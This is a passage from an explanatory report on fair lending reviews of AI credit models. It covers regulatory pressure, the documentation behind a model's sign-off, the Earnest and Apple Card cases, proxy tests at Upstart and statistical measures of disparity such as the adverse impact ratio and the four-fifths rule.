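Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objected that banks would decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending, and that the OCC had left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their banks' risks. The OCC does discuss boards, but in Morrison Foerster's summary they "may" set limits on AI risk and name accountable executives, which gives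 a fair lending team little help in stopping an executive who wants to use a model.

### Why lenders do the work

Interviewees mostly said that fair lending reviews exist because of regulators, particularly their examinations. One bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that the institution would not carry out its review if fair lending law posed no legal risk. Another described a fair lending team that used news of settlements to persuade colleagues to raise their standards.

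Lenders also tested less thoroughly when examiners didn't ask for more. One engineer said that companies tested credit models mainly by race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics, because they believed this was enough to satisfy regulators.

Much of this pressure on national banks has gone. In July 2025, the OCC announced in *Fair Lending* (2025) that its examiners would no longer request or review a bank's analysis of its disparate impact risk. They still examine banks for disparate treatment, partly by analyzing the data that mortgage lenders must report. In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC also adopted new standards for criticizing banks, meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*).

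A bank could reject more of the fairer alternatives to its models if its executives thought a penalty was less likely, even if its review procedure stayed the same. In a hypothetical example, a fairer model would cost the bank $2 million more in defaults than the original. If an executive sees a 10 percent chance that the original will lead to a $30 million penalty, the expected penalty is $3 million, and the executive picks the fairer model. If the chance falls to 4 percent, the expected penalty is $1.2 million, and the executive keeps the original, even though the fair lending team's tests and advice haven't changed.

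State regulators may keep up some of the pressure. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), they supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations. That is a share of banks, not loans, and many of the largest banks are national banks, which the OCC supervises. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that regulators have begun asking about AI in routine examinations, though such questions may not concern discrimination.

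State attorneys general can bring cases too. Massachusetts obtained a $2.5 million settlement from Earnest in 2025 after objecting to the company's use of average default rates at applicants' schools. Bank Director, a trade publication, quotes Mark Wuchte of the advisory firm Baker Tilly, who expects some banks to test less rigorously but most to continue because many states will not follow the federal retreat. He leads a risk advisory team for financial companies, so he knows the market but also has a commercial interest in it.

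### Companies outside these laws

Many technology companies employ responsible-AI staff to look for bias and other harms in their systems. Earlier studies reviewed by Black and colleagues found that these staff often lacked data on people's race or sex and struggled to turn broad principles into specific tests. By contrast, lenders covered by fair lending law must follow set procedures and have an accepted way to estimate race.

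Both groups still have to persuade colleagues who can ignore them. Fair lending staff sometimes appealed to conscience when the legal argument was not enough. One lawyer would ask colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what the company was doing.

The contrast suggests that the law makes companies test, but it comes from separate studies of different industries. Banks are also used to examiners checking many parts of their business, and the interviewees did not work for small banks. Insurance is heavily regulated too, but the interviewee who discussed it had seen no regular bias testing there. This suggests that lenders test because of fair lending examinations rather than regulation in general, though it is only one person's account.

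## What records does the sign-off rest on?

A model's approval rests on a file of documents that the lender's staff write while building and reviewing the model. The executive who approves the model may read only a summary, but a regulator or plaintiff may ask for the rest years later. No federal rule lists everything the file must contain. Its usual contents reflect what examiners ask for, what regulators have demanded in settlements, and what a lender would need to defend itself in court.

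The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Baseline Review Modules* (2026), the forms its examiners fill in, come closest to a federal checklist. The form on models has ten questions. Examiners ask how the lender tracks each model's purpose and data sources, how often it validates the model, what fair lending tests it runs and what it did about the results.

### The file, document by document

A complete file for a high-risk credit model would have ten parts.

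| Record | What it should contain | Legal question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model description and intended use | What the model predicts, the products and decisions it is for, who built it, the dates of each version | Which laws apply? What business need does the model serve? |
| Variable list with reasons | Every input, its source and its expected link to repayment | Disparate treatment: is any input a protected characteristic or a proxy? |
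| Training data record | The applicants, years and outcomes the model learned from, and any data the developers left out | Could the model be repeating past discrimination? |
| Validation report | Accuracy on data the model has not seen, and known weaknesses | Disparate impact, step 2: does the model meet the business need? |
| Disparity test results | Approval rates and prices by group, with the method and date | Disparate impact, step 1: is there a material gap? |
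| Log of alternatives | The accuracy and disparity of each candidate model, and why the lender rejected it | Disparate impact, step 3: was there a less discriminatory alternative? |
| Business justification memo | A summary of the evidence and the case for using the model despite a gap | Steps 2 and 3 |
| Approval or exception record | Who decided, when, on what advice and with what conditions | What did the company know, and why did it go ahead? |
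| Tests of rejection reasons | How the lender picks the reasons in its letters, and checks that they are right | Do the letters comply with Regulation B? |
| Monitoring plan | Dates of future tests, events that require an extra one, the person responsible | Do the earlier answers still hold? |

A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep color-coded lists of variables. Green variables have a clear and defensible connection to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are not allowed in a model. The number of late payments would normally be green.

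The training data record matters because a lender's repayment data leaves out the people it turned away. Some developers also train models to predict loan officers' decisions instead of repayment, and these models can pick up the officers' biases.

The validation report has a second, narrower use, which is to help show that a scoring system is statistically sound enough to use an applicant's age. According to the CFPB's guide for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), any system that fails this standard counts as judgmental and generally can't use age directly. A lender that scores age without a proper validation report may therefore have a disparate treatment problem. According to Orrick, banks invested in validation and documentation in large part because of the 2011 guidance on model risk, which regulators have since replaced.

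Rejection reasons need their own test because a complex model doesn't produce them automatically. Suppose a rejection letter lists high card balances as the main reason. A tester can lower the applicant's balances to the level of applicants who only just passed, rerun the model, and record how much the score improves. The tester then repeats this for other factors, changing one at a time. If changing late payments improves the score more, the letter gave the wrong main reason.

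The approval record should cover any executive's decision to use a model against the fair lending team's advice, and any underwriter's decision to override the model for a single applicant. Underwriter overrides can bring back the individual discretion that the model was supposed to limit, and the CFPB asks lenders how they justify, document and monitor them.

Lenders can legally discard application records before the deadline for borrowers to sue. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep those records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for business credit, while borrowers generally have five years to sue. A lender that deletes its data after 25 months could be sued in the fourth year and be unable to reproduce the results in its sign-off memo.

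### The business justification memo

When staff justify a disparity in a memo, report or slide deck, they write with regulators in mind. An outside specialist told Black and colleagues that the document describes the model, lists its variables, and gives its performance and test results. It also covers whether the lender found viable alternatives and, if so, why it did or didn't adopt them.

A useful memo defines the business need precisely enough for someone else to check whether an alternative meets it. Suppose a lender writes that it needs to keep annual losses on personal loans below 6 percent. Its baseline model is expected to produce losses of 5.6 percent, while an alternative would produce losses of 5.8 percent and narrow the approval gap by a third. The alternative meets the lender's own standard, so the lender would have trouble explaining in the memo why it rejected it. If the memo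 had said only that the lender needs an accurate model, the lender could have used that to justify rejecting almost any alternative.

Lenders therefore have a reason to be vague, or to set the standard after they have seen the results. A benchmark dated before the search began is better evidence than one that first appears in the memo.

Interviewees described much of this work as defensive. One bank lawyer said the search for alternatives was well documented so that the bank could show "we've done our homework." An engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search, mostly to satisfy the regulator, and that this was far from wanting to find a better model. The log of alternatives is the best check on a memo stating that no viable alternative exists. If the log shows that staff removed one variable at a time from a model with hundreds and then stopped, that statement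 deserves little weight.

### What a lender can keep confidential

Most of the file is open to regulators and, in a lawsuit, to the other side. Lenders try to protect the sensitive parts by having lawyers direct the tests. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to seek or give legal advice, and a related doctrine protects work done in anticipation of a lawsuit. Neither covers the underlying facts. A lender may be able to withhold its lawyer's analysis of an approval gap but would still have to hand over relevant application data, from which the other side's expert could calculate the gap.

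Copying a lawyer on a routine test report doesn't turn it into legal advice. A lender also usually can't rely on a privileged analysis in its defense and still keep it secret.

Congress created a separate privilege for self-tests in 1996. The Federal Reserve Board (1997) wrote the original rules for credit, in consultation with HUD, which had to write similar ones for the Fair Housing Act. The credit rules are now in CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*. To qualify, a voluntary test must meet two conditions:

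- The lender designed and used it specifically to check its compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B.
- It creates information that the lender doesn't have and couldn't derive from its loan files or other credit records.

The standard example is a lender that sends fictitious applicants, perhaps in matched pairs, to see how its loan officers treat them. A survey of mortgage applicants can also qualify. The official commentary excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how lenders usually compare approval rates by group, so the rule doesn't protect the most important tests of a credit model. It is less clear whether the rule covers running invented applicants through a model. A lender could argue that they are like human testers, but the commentary doesn't discuss models, and a court might see the exercise as an ordinary analysis of the lender's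 own system.

Even a qualifying test is privileged only if the lender takes appropriate corrective action when the results show that a violation is more likely than not. That can include offering credit to an applicant it wrongly refused. The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily shows the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, or uses them to defend itself, though it may share them with a compliance consultant. The privilege never covers the fact that a test took place, or its method, scope and dates, all of which CFPB examiners ask about.

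When the final rules came out, BankersOnline, a trade publication, concluded that "the harbor is small and the entrance is very narrow." Events in 2026 may have narrowed the privilege further. It doesn't apply in a lawsuit brought only under a state's fair lending law, and state law is now the firmer basis for many disparate impact claims outside housing. To qualify, a test must also check compliance with the federal Act, so if the Act doesn't cover disparate impact, as the Bureau now maintains, a test for disparate impact may not qualify.

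### The advice not to test

A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing when the law doesn't require it could add to a company's legal risk. If a lender never measures a disparity, a plaintiff has to find it. But once staff have measured it and sent a report to an executive, the plaintiff can ask for the report and use it to show that the lender knew.

Evidence that a lender knew of the harm could increase punitive damages. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, these can reach $10,000 in an individual case and, in a class action, the lesser of $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth. The evidence could also help a plaintiff prove intent, as the Bureau's new reading of the Act requires. A lender that knows a variable hurts Black applicants doesn't necessarily intend the harm, but a plaintiff would certainly use the report to argue that it does. Lenders have further reason to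 worry because the self-test privilege is narrow. When regulators first proposed it, BankersOnline warned that it would leave compliance audits open to examiners and possible referral to the Justice Department.

The main reply is that a lender can't hide a disparity by declining to measure it, because others can still calculate it from the applications. Without earlier tests, the lender has to argue business need after the fact. A regulator may also treat the failure to test as a violation in itself, as Massachusetts did in the Earnest case.

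The report is most damaging if the lender finds a large gap and does nothing about it. Lawyers worried about this could insist that, before the test begins, the lender agree on how it will respond.

### Earnest: a file with gaps

Earnest, a student lender, settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General in July 2025 for $2.5 million. The settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations in unusual detail. Earnest denied them and admitted no violation, and no court ruled on them.

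The first concerned the cohort default rate, which the U.S. Department of Education calculates for each college from how often its former students default on their loans. Until September 13, 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used this rate as one component of each applicant's score, and a higher score brought a lower interest rate. A graduate with a perfect payment record could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

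The second was a rule that automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card. Earnest applied it before the full application, without assessing whether the person could repay, and dropped it on June 30, 2023. Regulation B allows lenders to ask about immigration status when they determine creditworthiness, but the attorney general objected to the automatic refusal, which she said created a risk of disparate outcomes by national origin. Federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction. Saul, Arethusa and Sans (2026) report in *Takeaways From CFPB's Retreat On Immigrant Fair Lending* that in January 2026 the CFPB withdrew a 2023 joint statement with the Justice Department on immigration status and credit.

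Many of the other allegations were about records. Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. Its written policy required senior approval to depart from a model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters could override the model on approvals and prices, and they had no established way to record why. Investigators also read internal messages in which underwriters discussed one another's biases. The company later built a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate decisions from the refinancing business. A record of its training data should have made that problem visible.

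Employees chose the reasons given in rejection letters from a drop-down menu, and versions of the menu left out some of the educational variables that the models scored. When the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the credit model had rejected the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its decision.

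Earnest's policy also required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion complied with the company's fair lending rules. According to the attorney general, the officer never received one. An unused policy like this can hurt a lender more than no policy, because it shows that the company knew the right check and failed to carry it out.

Earnest must now do the following:

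- Test its underwriting models every year, along with the fixed rules that reject applicants automatically.
- Define trigger events for extra tests. Examples include a new or updated model, a credible complaint from an employee, and a change in regulatory guidance or industry practice.
- Keep an inventory of its models, updated at least once a year. For each model, it must record the algorithms, the training and test data, the parameters, the dates of use and the fair lending test results.
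- Document every algorithmic underwriting decision and keep the record for four years. The data must include the inputs, the prediction, how Earnest used it, the price and whether the borrower later fell behind.
- Appoint an algorithmic oversight team with a chairperson, and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions.
- Check that the reasons in its rejection letters are accurate, and use interpretable models for underwriting.

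It must also stop using default rates and school rankings as inputs. It must send the attorney general an initial report, followed by annual reports for three years, and supply raw data on request.

In *No AI Law?*, an article for the law firm Hudson Cook, Metrey (2025) recommends that other lenders consider similar measures. The attorney general alleged that Earnest broke the law each time it used the default rate variable, and the settlement bans the variable regardless of test results. Metrey therefore understates the objection when he reads it as being about Earnest's failure to test the variable and not about its use of the data.

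A lender that copied the Earnest terms would still have gaps in its file. The Massachusetts Attorney General did not specify how to measure disparity or how much disparity would be acceptable. The terms also do not expressly require a search for less discriminatory alternatives, so a lender could follow all of them and have no evidence to offer at the third step of a disparate impact claim.

### Apple Card: a file that satisfied the regulator

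In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder reported a similar experience. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and made the credit decisions, reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. Investigators reviewed several thousand pages of records from Apple and Goldman Sachs and interviewed people who had complained. They also ran a regression on nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers, submitted between the card's launch and the first complaints. A regression like this estimates whether sex is still associated with the outcome after accounting for credit history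 and finances. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

The bank's records described a fair lending program meant to keep prohibited characteristics out of its policy and model and to prevent disparate impacts. They also allowed the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, using factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

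The New York State Department of Financial Services still criticized the bank's customer service and transparency. Customers had to wait six months to appeal their credit terms, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints. Staff could not explain the entrepreneur's result to him, even though the bank could later explain such decisions to the regulator. The law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal but not for a low limit, so the staff's failure to explain did not violate it. The department also thought that pressure to meet a launch date had left the bank unprepared for surprised customers.

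The department's investigation cleared the card of the specific accusation, but the department published little evidence on disparate impact. It compared men and women with the same credit characteristics, which leaves out any gap that comes from the characteristics themselves, and it acknowledged that credit scores can reflect past discrimination. It published no approval rates or credit limits by sex and described no search for a less discriminatory model.

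### The January 2025 examination findings

The CFPB looked much more deeply into lenders' models in its last examinations under the Biden administration. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) came out on the Friday before the January 2025 inauguration, according to a speaker on *The FinReg Frontier*, a podcast from the law firm Troutman. It names no companies and may be describing a single lender even where it uses the plural.

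At credit card lenders, examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones, and concluded that the scoring models contributed. They used freely available software to build alternatives, keeping the lenders' type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a version that appeared to narrow the gaps meaningfully with comparable accuracy. They gave no figures for the reduction in the gaps or the accuracy, so outsiders can't judge how good the alternatives were.

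Examiners told the lenders to search for alternatives themselves and to keep better records. When a test revealed a disparity, the lender had to document the specific business need the model served, the benchmark for meeting that need, and how it weighed the disparity against the need. If the need was to predict default accurately, the lender had to record how each alternative affected accuracy and why it chose its model.

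Some of the auto lenders' models used more than a thousand input variables, and the lenders had not adequately reviewed these for fair lending risk before adding them. They kept any variable that seemed to improve accuracy, even if it might predict a protected characteristic, and did not require staff to measure the improvement. They also had not checked that their method of selecting rejection reasons gave accurate results.

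The CFPB announced in its *Semi-Annual Report* (2025) that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. In its July 2026 procedures, it tells examiners to skip the parts of an older interagency manual that refer to disparate impact. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm blog, compared the new examination modules with the previous version and found that the Bureau had deleted a paragraph recognizing disparate impact as a way to prove discrimination. The number of supervisory events was also set to fall by half, according to an internal email described in Bloomberg Government's *CFPB to Slash Examinations, Switch to All-Virtual Reviews*.

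The findings on proxies and rejection letters concern rules that remain in force. The ten questions about models are the same as those in the CFPB's *ECOA Baseline Review* (2019). Examiners can still ask whether a lender tests its models for fair lending risk and checks their performance by group. A lender without test results would have to admit having none, although an examiner would no longer pursue a disparate impact violation.

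In June 2026, the CFPB removed 35 *Supervisory Highlights* reports from its website. Mark McArdle, a former CFPB official now at the mortgage company Newrez, told American Banker that companies had relied on such reports to show state regulators why they had taken certain compliance steps. Outside archives still have copies, so a lender can attach one to its file.

Mortgage lenders must also meet requirements set by the companies that buy their loans. Since March 2026, Freddie Mac, one of the two big government-backed buyers, has required lenders to have AI governance that covers bias controls and auditable documentation, according to National Mortgage Professional. Fannie Mae, the other, introduced its own AI governance framework in August and extended some of its expectations to lenders' vendors and subcontractors.

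## How do reviewers look for disparate treatment and proxies?

Reviewers first read a model's list of variables, remove any protected characteristics, and question anything that has no obvious link to repayment. Some lenders also test whether a variable predicts default mainly because it reveals who belongs to a protected group. Neither method can rule out proxies in a machine-learning model, because the model may combine harmless-looking inputs into a stand-in for race or sex.

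### Reading the variable list

An input that directly records race or sex is the easiest form of disparate treatment to find. Many lenders try to prevent it by keeping such data away from the people who build models. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the bank did not want anyone "putting race or ethnicity, or anything like that in a model." But developers without data on race can't check whether a new variable is a proxy for it.

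Reviewers then consider whether each remaining variable is, in one outside specialist's words, "intuitively related to credit worthiness", which helps them decide whether to put it on the lender's green, yellow or red list. An applicant's brand of phone might predict default, but a reviewer would want to know why before allowing it in the model.

This is a matter of judgment, and people can think of a plausible reason for almost any variable. Relman Colfax noted in its second report on Upstart that some lenders flag variables this way partly because they run no statistical proxy tests, or run them only on selected variables.

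Upstart's list contained no protected characteristics, and most of its variables were versions of ordinary credit data. Less common ones included the year of the applicant's latest degree and the average income of graduates from the same school. The monitor tested every variable instead of judging whether these were plausible. For the race tests, its analysts saw mostly generic labels instead of variable names, so they had little chance to treat education data more harshly than the rest.

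### Why age is different

Many ordinary credit variables measure time, such as how long an account has been open, so they tend to rise with age. The law is also more lenient about the use of age, as long as it does not disadvantage applicants aged 62 and over. As Relman Colfax pointed out in its third report, even a variable that serves only as a proxy for age may be lawful if it favors older applicants.

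Lenders often limit the link to age by capping these variables. With a cap of 120 months, an account that has been open for 30 years counts the same as one open for 10. Upstart sets its caps by estimating how each variable relates to being 62 or older. The method works only if that relationship doesn't reverse as the variable increases.

A cap doesn't always help older people. If a longer credit history improves the score, the cap removes an advantage the law would have let them keep.

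### Testing a variable

Relman Colfax wrote in 2021 that agencies and courts had not clearly defined a close proxy. The firm looked for variables that strongly predict a protected characteristic and whose contribution to the credit model comes entirely or in significant part from that link. Under this test, a correlation with race is not enough to make a variable a close proxy.

The monitor's method had three steps:

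1. **Predict the characteristic.** Analysts train a separate model to predict each borrower's race, sex or age group from the lender's inputs. They compare its accuracy with random guessing in proportion to the size of each group.
2. **Rank the variables.** They measure how strongly each variable separates the groups and flag the strongest.
3. **Retrain within each group.** They train the credit model on members of one group only, with and without the flagged variables. Everyone in the data now has the same characteristic, so a variable can't improve the predictions by revealing it. Any improvement must come from something else.

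For the second step, the monitor used a statistic called Information Value. For two groups, A and B, its standard formula is:

IV = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of group A with the variable's i-th value, and bᵢ is the corresponding share of group B. The analyst sums the results over all values. An IV of zero means the variable gives no information about group membership, and the monitor flagged any variable with an IV above 0.3.

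In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of two groups, A and B. Twelve percent of group A and 6 percent of group B default. The lender is considering three yes-or-no variables.

| Variable | Share of group A | Share of group B | IV | Difference in default rates, all borrowers | Difference within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops at a certain discount chain | 80% | 20% | 1.66 | 3.6 points | 0 points |
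| Missed a payment last year | 40% | 20% | 0.20 | 15.7 points | 15 points |
| Has a prepaid phone | 80% | 20% | 1.66 | 4.4 points | 1.25 points |

The chain's customers default at a rate of 10.8 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for everyone else. But within each group, customers and non-customers default at the same rate. The variable predicts default only because most customers belong to group A, so it is a close proxy for group membership.

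Missed payments are twice as common in group A, so this variable also correlates with group membership. It is not a proxy, because borrowers who missed a payment default far more often than others in their own group. It could still lower group A's approval rate, which reviewers assess in the disparate impact test.

The prepaid phone variable is harder to classify. About 28 percent of its apparent predictive value remains within the groups (1.25 of 4.4 points), so it is largely but not solely a proxy. With enough borrowers, the lender could show that the remaining 1.25 points are statistically significant, and a reviewer who checked only whether some predictive value remained would clear the variable.

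The third step also depends on how reviewers define the groups. For race, the monitor planned to train one model on white applicants and another on all others. The second group would include Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, so a variable could improve that model by distinguishing between them. Training a separate model for each group would avoid this problem, if the lender had enough borrowers in each.

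### What the monitor found at Upstart

The monitor measured accuracy in the first step with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For age, precision is the share of borrowers labeled 62 or older who are that old, and recall is the share of all borrowers 62 or older that the model labels correctly. The monitor tried a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

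| Characteristic | Random guessing | Linear model | Random forest | Variables with an IV above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 | None; all were below 0.1 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 | None |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 | Some |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because random guessing does worse when a group is rare.

The monitor concluded that no individual variable was likely to be a close proxy for race, national origin or sex, and it did not go on to the third step. The improvement over random guessing was about 0.10 for sex and 0.06 for race and national origin. The monitor considered these improvements too small to matter, but its reports give no cut-off. The race labels were estimates, and random errors in them would make the inputs look less predictive of race than they are.

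By contrast, a simple model could identify many of the older borrowers, even though Upstart's list did not include age and its time-related variables were already capped. Deleting a protected characteristic therefore does not show that a model treats people equally, because the remaining inputs may carry much of the same information.

The monitor then retrained Upstart's model on borrowers under 62 and, separately, on those aged 62 and over. Removing the flagged variables did not change accuracy much, but the effects were statistically significant in at least one of the two models. The monitor inferred that the variables were not only proxies for age.

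That inference is sound but limited, because the monitor's definition also covers variables that are *largely* proxies. As with the prepaid phone, a small remaining effect doesn't show whether a variable is largely a proxy. The monitor also removed the flagged variables together, so one useful variable could have hidden a proxy among the others.

In a second check, Upstart supplied figures on a set of unusual variables that it could not cap. These variables contributed almost equally to the predictions for older and younger applicants, which gave some further reassurance. The monitor still recommended a tighter cap on graduation year, but said it did so because people generally see unconventional variables as riskier, not because of its test results.

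In its final report, Relman Colfax described its method as more rigorous than many that lenders routinely use. The model passed these proxy tests but approved Black applicants at a materially lower rate than white applicants.

### Combinations of inputs

The monitor acknowledged that its method could miss proxies that form inside a model. A machine-learning model can combine several inputs into an interaction variable, which may predict race even if none of the inputs does so alone.

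Suppose that half the borrowers in each of two groups rent their homes, and half have a store credit card. In group A, only the renters have store cards, and in group B, only the non-renters do. Each variable alone has an IV of zero, but together they identify every borrower's group. A decision tree that splits borrowers first by renting and then by store card could give everyone in group A a worse score. Real data is rarely this neat, but a model with hundreds of inputs can combine them in many ways.

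The monitor's first step offers some protection, because a random forest can also combine inputs. At Upstart, the forest predicted race slightly less well than the linear model did, which is weak evidence that few combinations of inputs revealed race. But a forest trained to predict race may not form the same combinations as a model trained to predict default. Also, a combination that accurately identified the race of only a few people would barely change the F1 score.

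The monitor concluded that it could not rule out proxies. It suggested that Upstart keep weighing this risk, and the option of a more interpretable model, against the benefits of its existing model. Upstart said it already did. The 2024 final report repeated the warning about combinations.

Reviewers can check for this problem more directly by applying the same tests inside the credit model. Each decision tree sorts applicants into final groups, called leaves. A reviewer can treat membership in a leaf as a variable, calculate its IV, and check whether it still predicts default within each racial group. In a neural network, the reviewer can test the network's intermediate values. Some of these thousands of features will correlate with race by chance, so the reviewer should confirm any finding on new data. A lender can also limit the model to combining certain pairs of inputs and add those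 pairs to the variable list, though this may make the model less accurate.

Text makes the review harder. A lender could use a language model to convert the descriptions of an applicant's bank transactions into an embedding, which is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A reviewer can't judge whether any one of those numbers has an intuitive link to repayment. The original text may also mention a mosque, a foreign money-transfer service or a women's clothing shop, and deleting the obvious words will leave subtler clues to the applicant's religion, national origin or sex.

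The monitor's first and third steps would still work on the embedding as a whole. A reviewer could test whether the embedding predicts race, and whether adding it improves default predictions among borrowers of the same race. Even if it predicts race, the credit model may not be using that information. The reviewer could then change one detail, such as replacing the mosque with a church, and see whether the score changes. A change in the score would be direct evidence of different treatment, but the test covers only the details that someone thought to change.

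### Intent under the 2026 rule

The CFPB's 2026 rule also requires proof that the lender intended the proxy to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic, but the monitor's tests did not examine motive.

A statistical test can help prove that a variable acts as a proxy, but it can't show why the lender used it. If an algorithm picked the discount-chain variable from thousands of candidates, and the developers had never seen data on race, it would be hard to argue that anyone intended to disadvantage group A. That becomes easier to argue if a reviewer reports the problem and an executive keeps the variable anyway.

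The rule covers advantages as well as disadvantages, so a lender could violate it by choosing a variable as a stand-in for race in order to approve more Black applicants.

Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to focus their credit compliance programs on disparate treatment and proxies, without abandoning disparate impact analysis.

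## How is a disparity measured, and how large must it be to matter?

Reviewers usually express a gap in approvals as a ratio and a gap in scores or prices as a number of standard deviations. They then ask whether chance could explain the gap and whether it is big enough to matter. No federal credit law sets a threshold for either question. Many American lenders investigate an approval ratio below 0.90, while the better-known 0.80 threshold comes from guidelines on hiring.

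### The measures

Suppose 8,000 white and 2,000 Black people apply for a loan. The lender's model approves 6,400 of the white applicants (80 percent) and 1,200 of the Black applicants (60 percent).

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group:

AIR = p_B / p_W = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

The marginal effect is the difference between the same two rates:

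ME = p_B − p_W = 0.60 − 0.80 = −20 percentage points

Analysts can easily convert this figure into a number of people. The lender would have to approve another 400 Black applicants to close the gap. Analysts can also use a regression to estimate a marginal effect, which is the change in the probability of approval associated with group membership when other factors stay the same.

Both measures suit yes-or-no decisions. For interest rates and credit limits, reviewers use the standardized mean difference (SMD), where m is a group's average and s is the standard deviation among all applicants:

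SMD = (m_B − m_W) / s

Relman Colfax also uses the SMD for model scores, because a lender may combine a score with other factors before deciding. If Black applicants get an average rate of 24 percent and white applicants 22 percent, and the standard deviation is 8 percentage points, the SMD is 0.25. At a lender whose rates vary less, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same 2-point gap gives an SMD of 0.40. The extra cost to borrowers is the same in both cases, so a reviewer should also look at the gap in points.

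The two-proportion z-test measures how surprising a gap in approvals would be if both groups really had the same chance of approval:

z = (p_W − p_B) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_W + 1/n_B) ]

Here p is the overall approval rate, and n_W and n_B are the numbers of applicants. In the example, p is 0.76, the denominator is about 0.0107, and z is about 18.7. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme only 5 percent of the time. For scores and prices, analysts compare averages with a similar test, the t-test.

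### Chance and size

The z-test depends heavily on the number of applicants, as two variations on the example show.

| White and Black applicants | Approval rates | AIR | Marginal effect | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 2,000 | 80% and 60% | 0.75 | −20 points | 18.7 |
| 80 and 20 | 80% and 60% | 0.75 | −20 points | 1.87 |
| 8,000 and 2,000 | 80% and 77.5% | 0.97 | −2.5 points | 2.5 |

With 100 applicants, the 20-point gap is not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 43-point disadvantage for Black applicants to a 3-point advantage, so the lender can't rule out either a large gap or no gap. With 10,000 applicants, a gap of 2.5 points is significant even though it amounts to only 50 approvals.

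At a large lender, almost every difference between groups is statistically significant, so the lender also needs to judge practical significance, meaning whether a gap is large enough to matter. At a small lender, even a serious gap may not be statistically significant, so the lender can miss it by relying on z alone.

### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines generally require an employer to validate a test that has an adverse impact, for example by showing that scores predict job performance. As a simple rule for deciding when to ask for that evidence, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's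 rate (EEOC, 1978).

The same paragraph allows exceptions. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive has made the applicant pool atypical. An employer with too few applicants can look at a longer period, or at results from the same test elsewhere.

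*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, a paper in Management Science, found that the rule could often lead to large errors of both kinds, false alarms and missed disparities, because the ratio doesn't account for sample size. In the 100-applicant example, approving one more Black applicant would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.81. With 10,000 applicants, approval rates of 80 and 65 percent also give 0.81, which passes the rule, even though z is about 14 and Black applicants receive 300 fewer approvals than they would at the 80 percent rate.

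The guidelines may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued on June 9, describes them as "still in effect today" but concludes that they are unlawful. Its main objection is that the guidelines burden employers with validation studies and push them toward decisions based on race. The office would still let plaintiffs use statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

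The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review. In its agenda, the EEOC projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but National Law Review noted that no final rule had followed, and none had appeared by early December. Rescission would not end disparate impact claims, because Title VII has expressly provided for them since 1991.

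### Why courts don't treat it as a legal test

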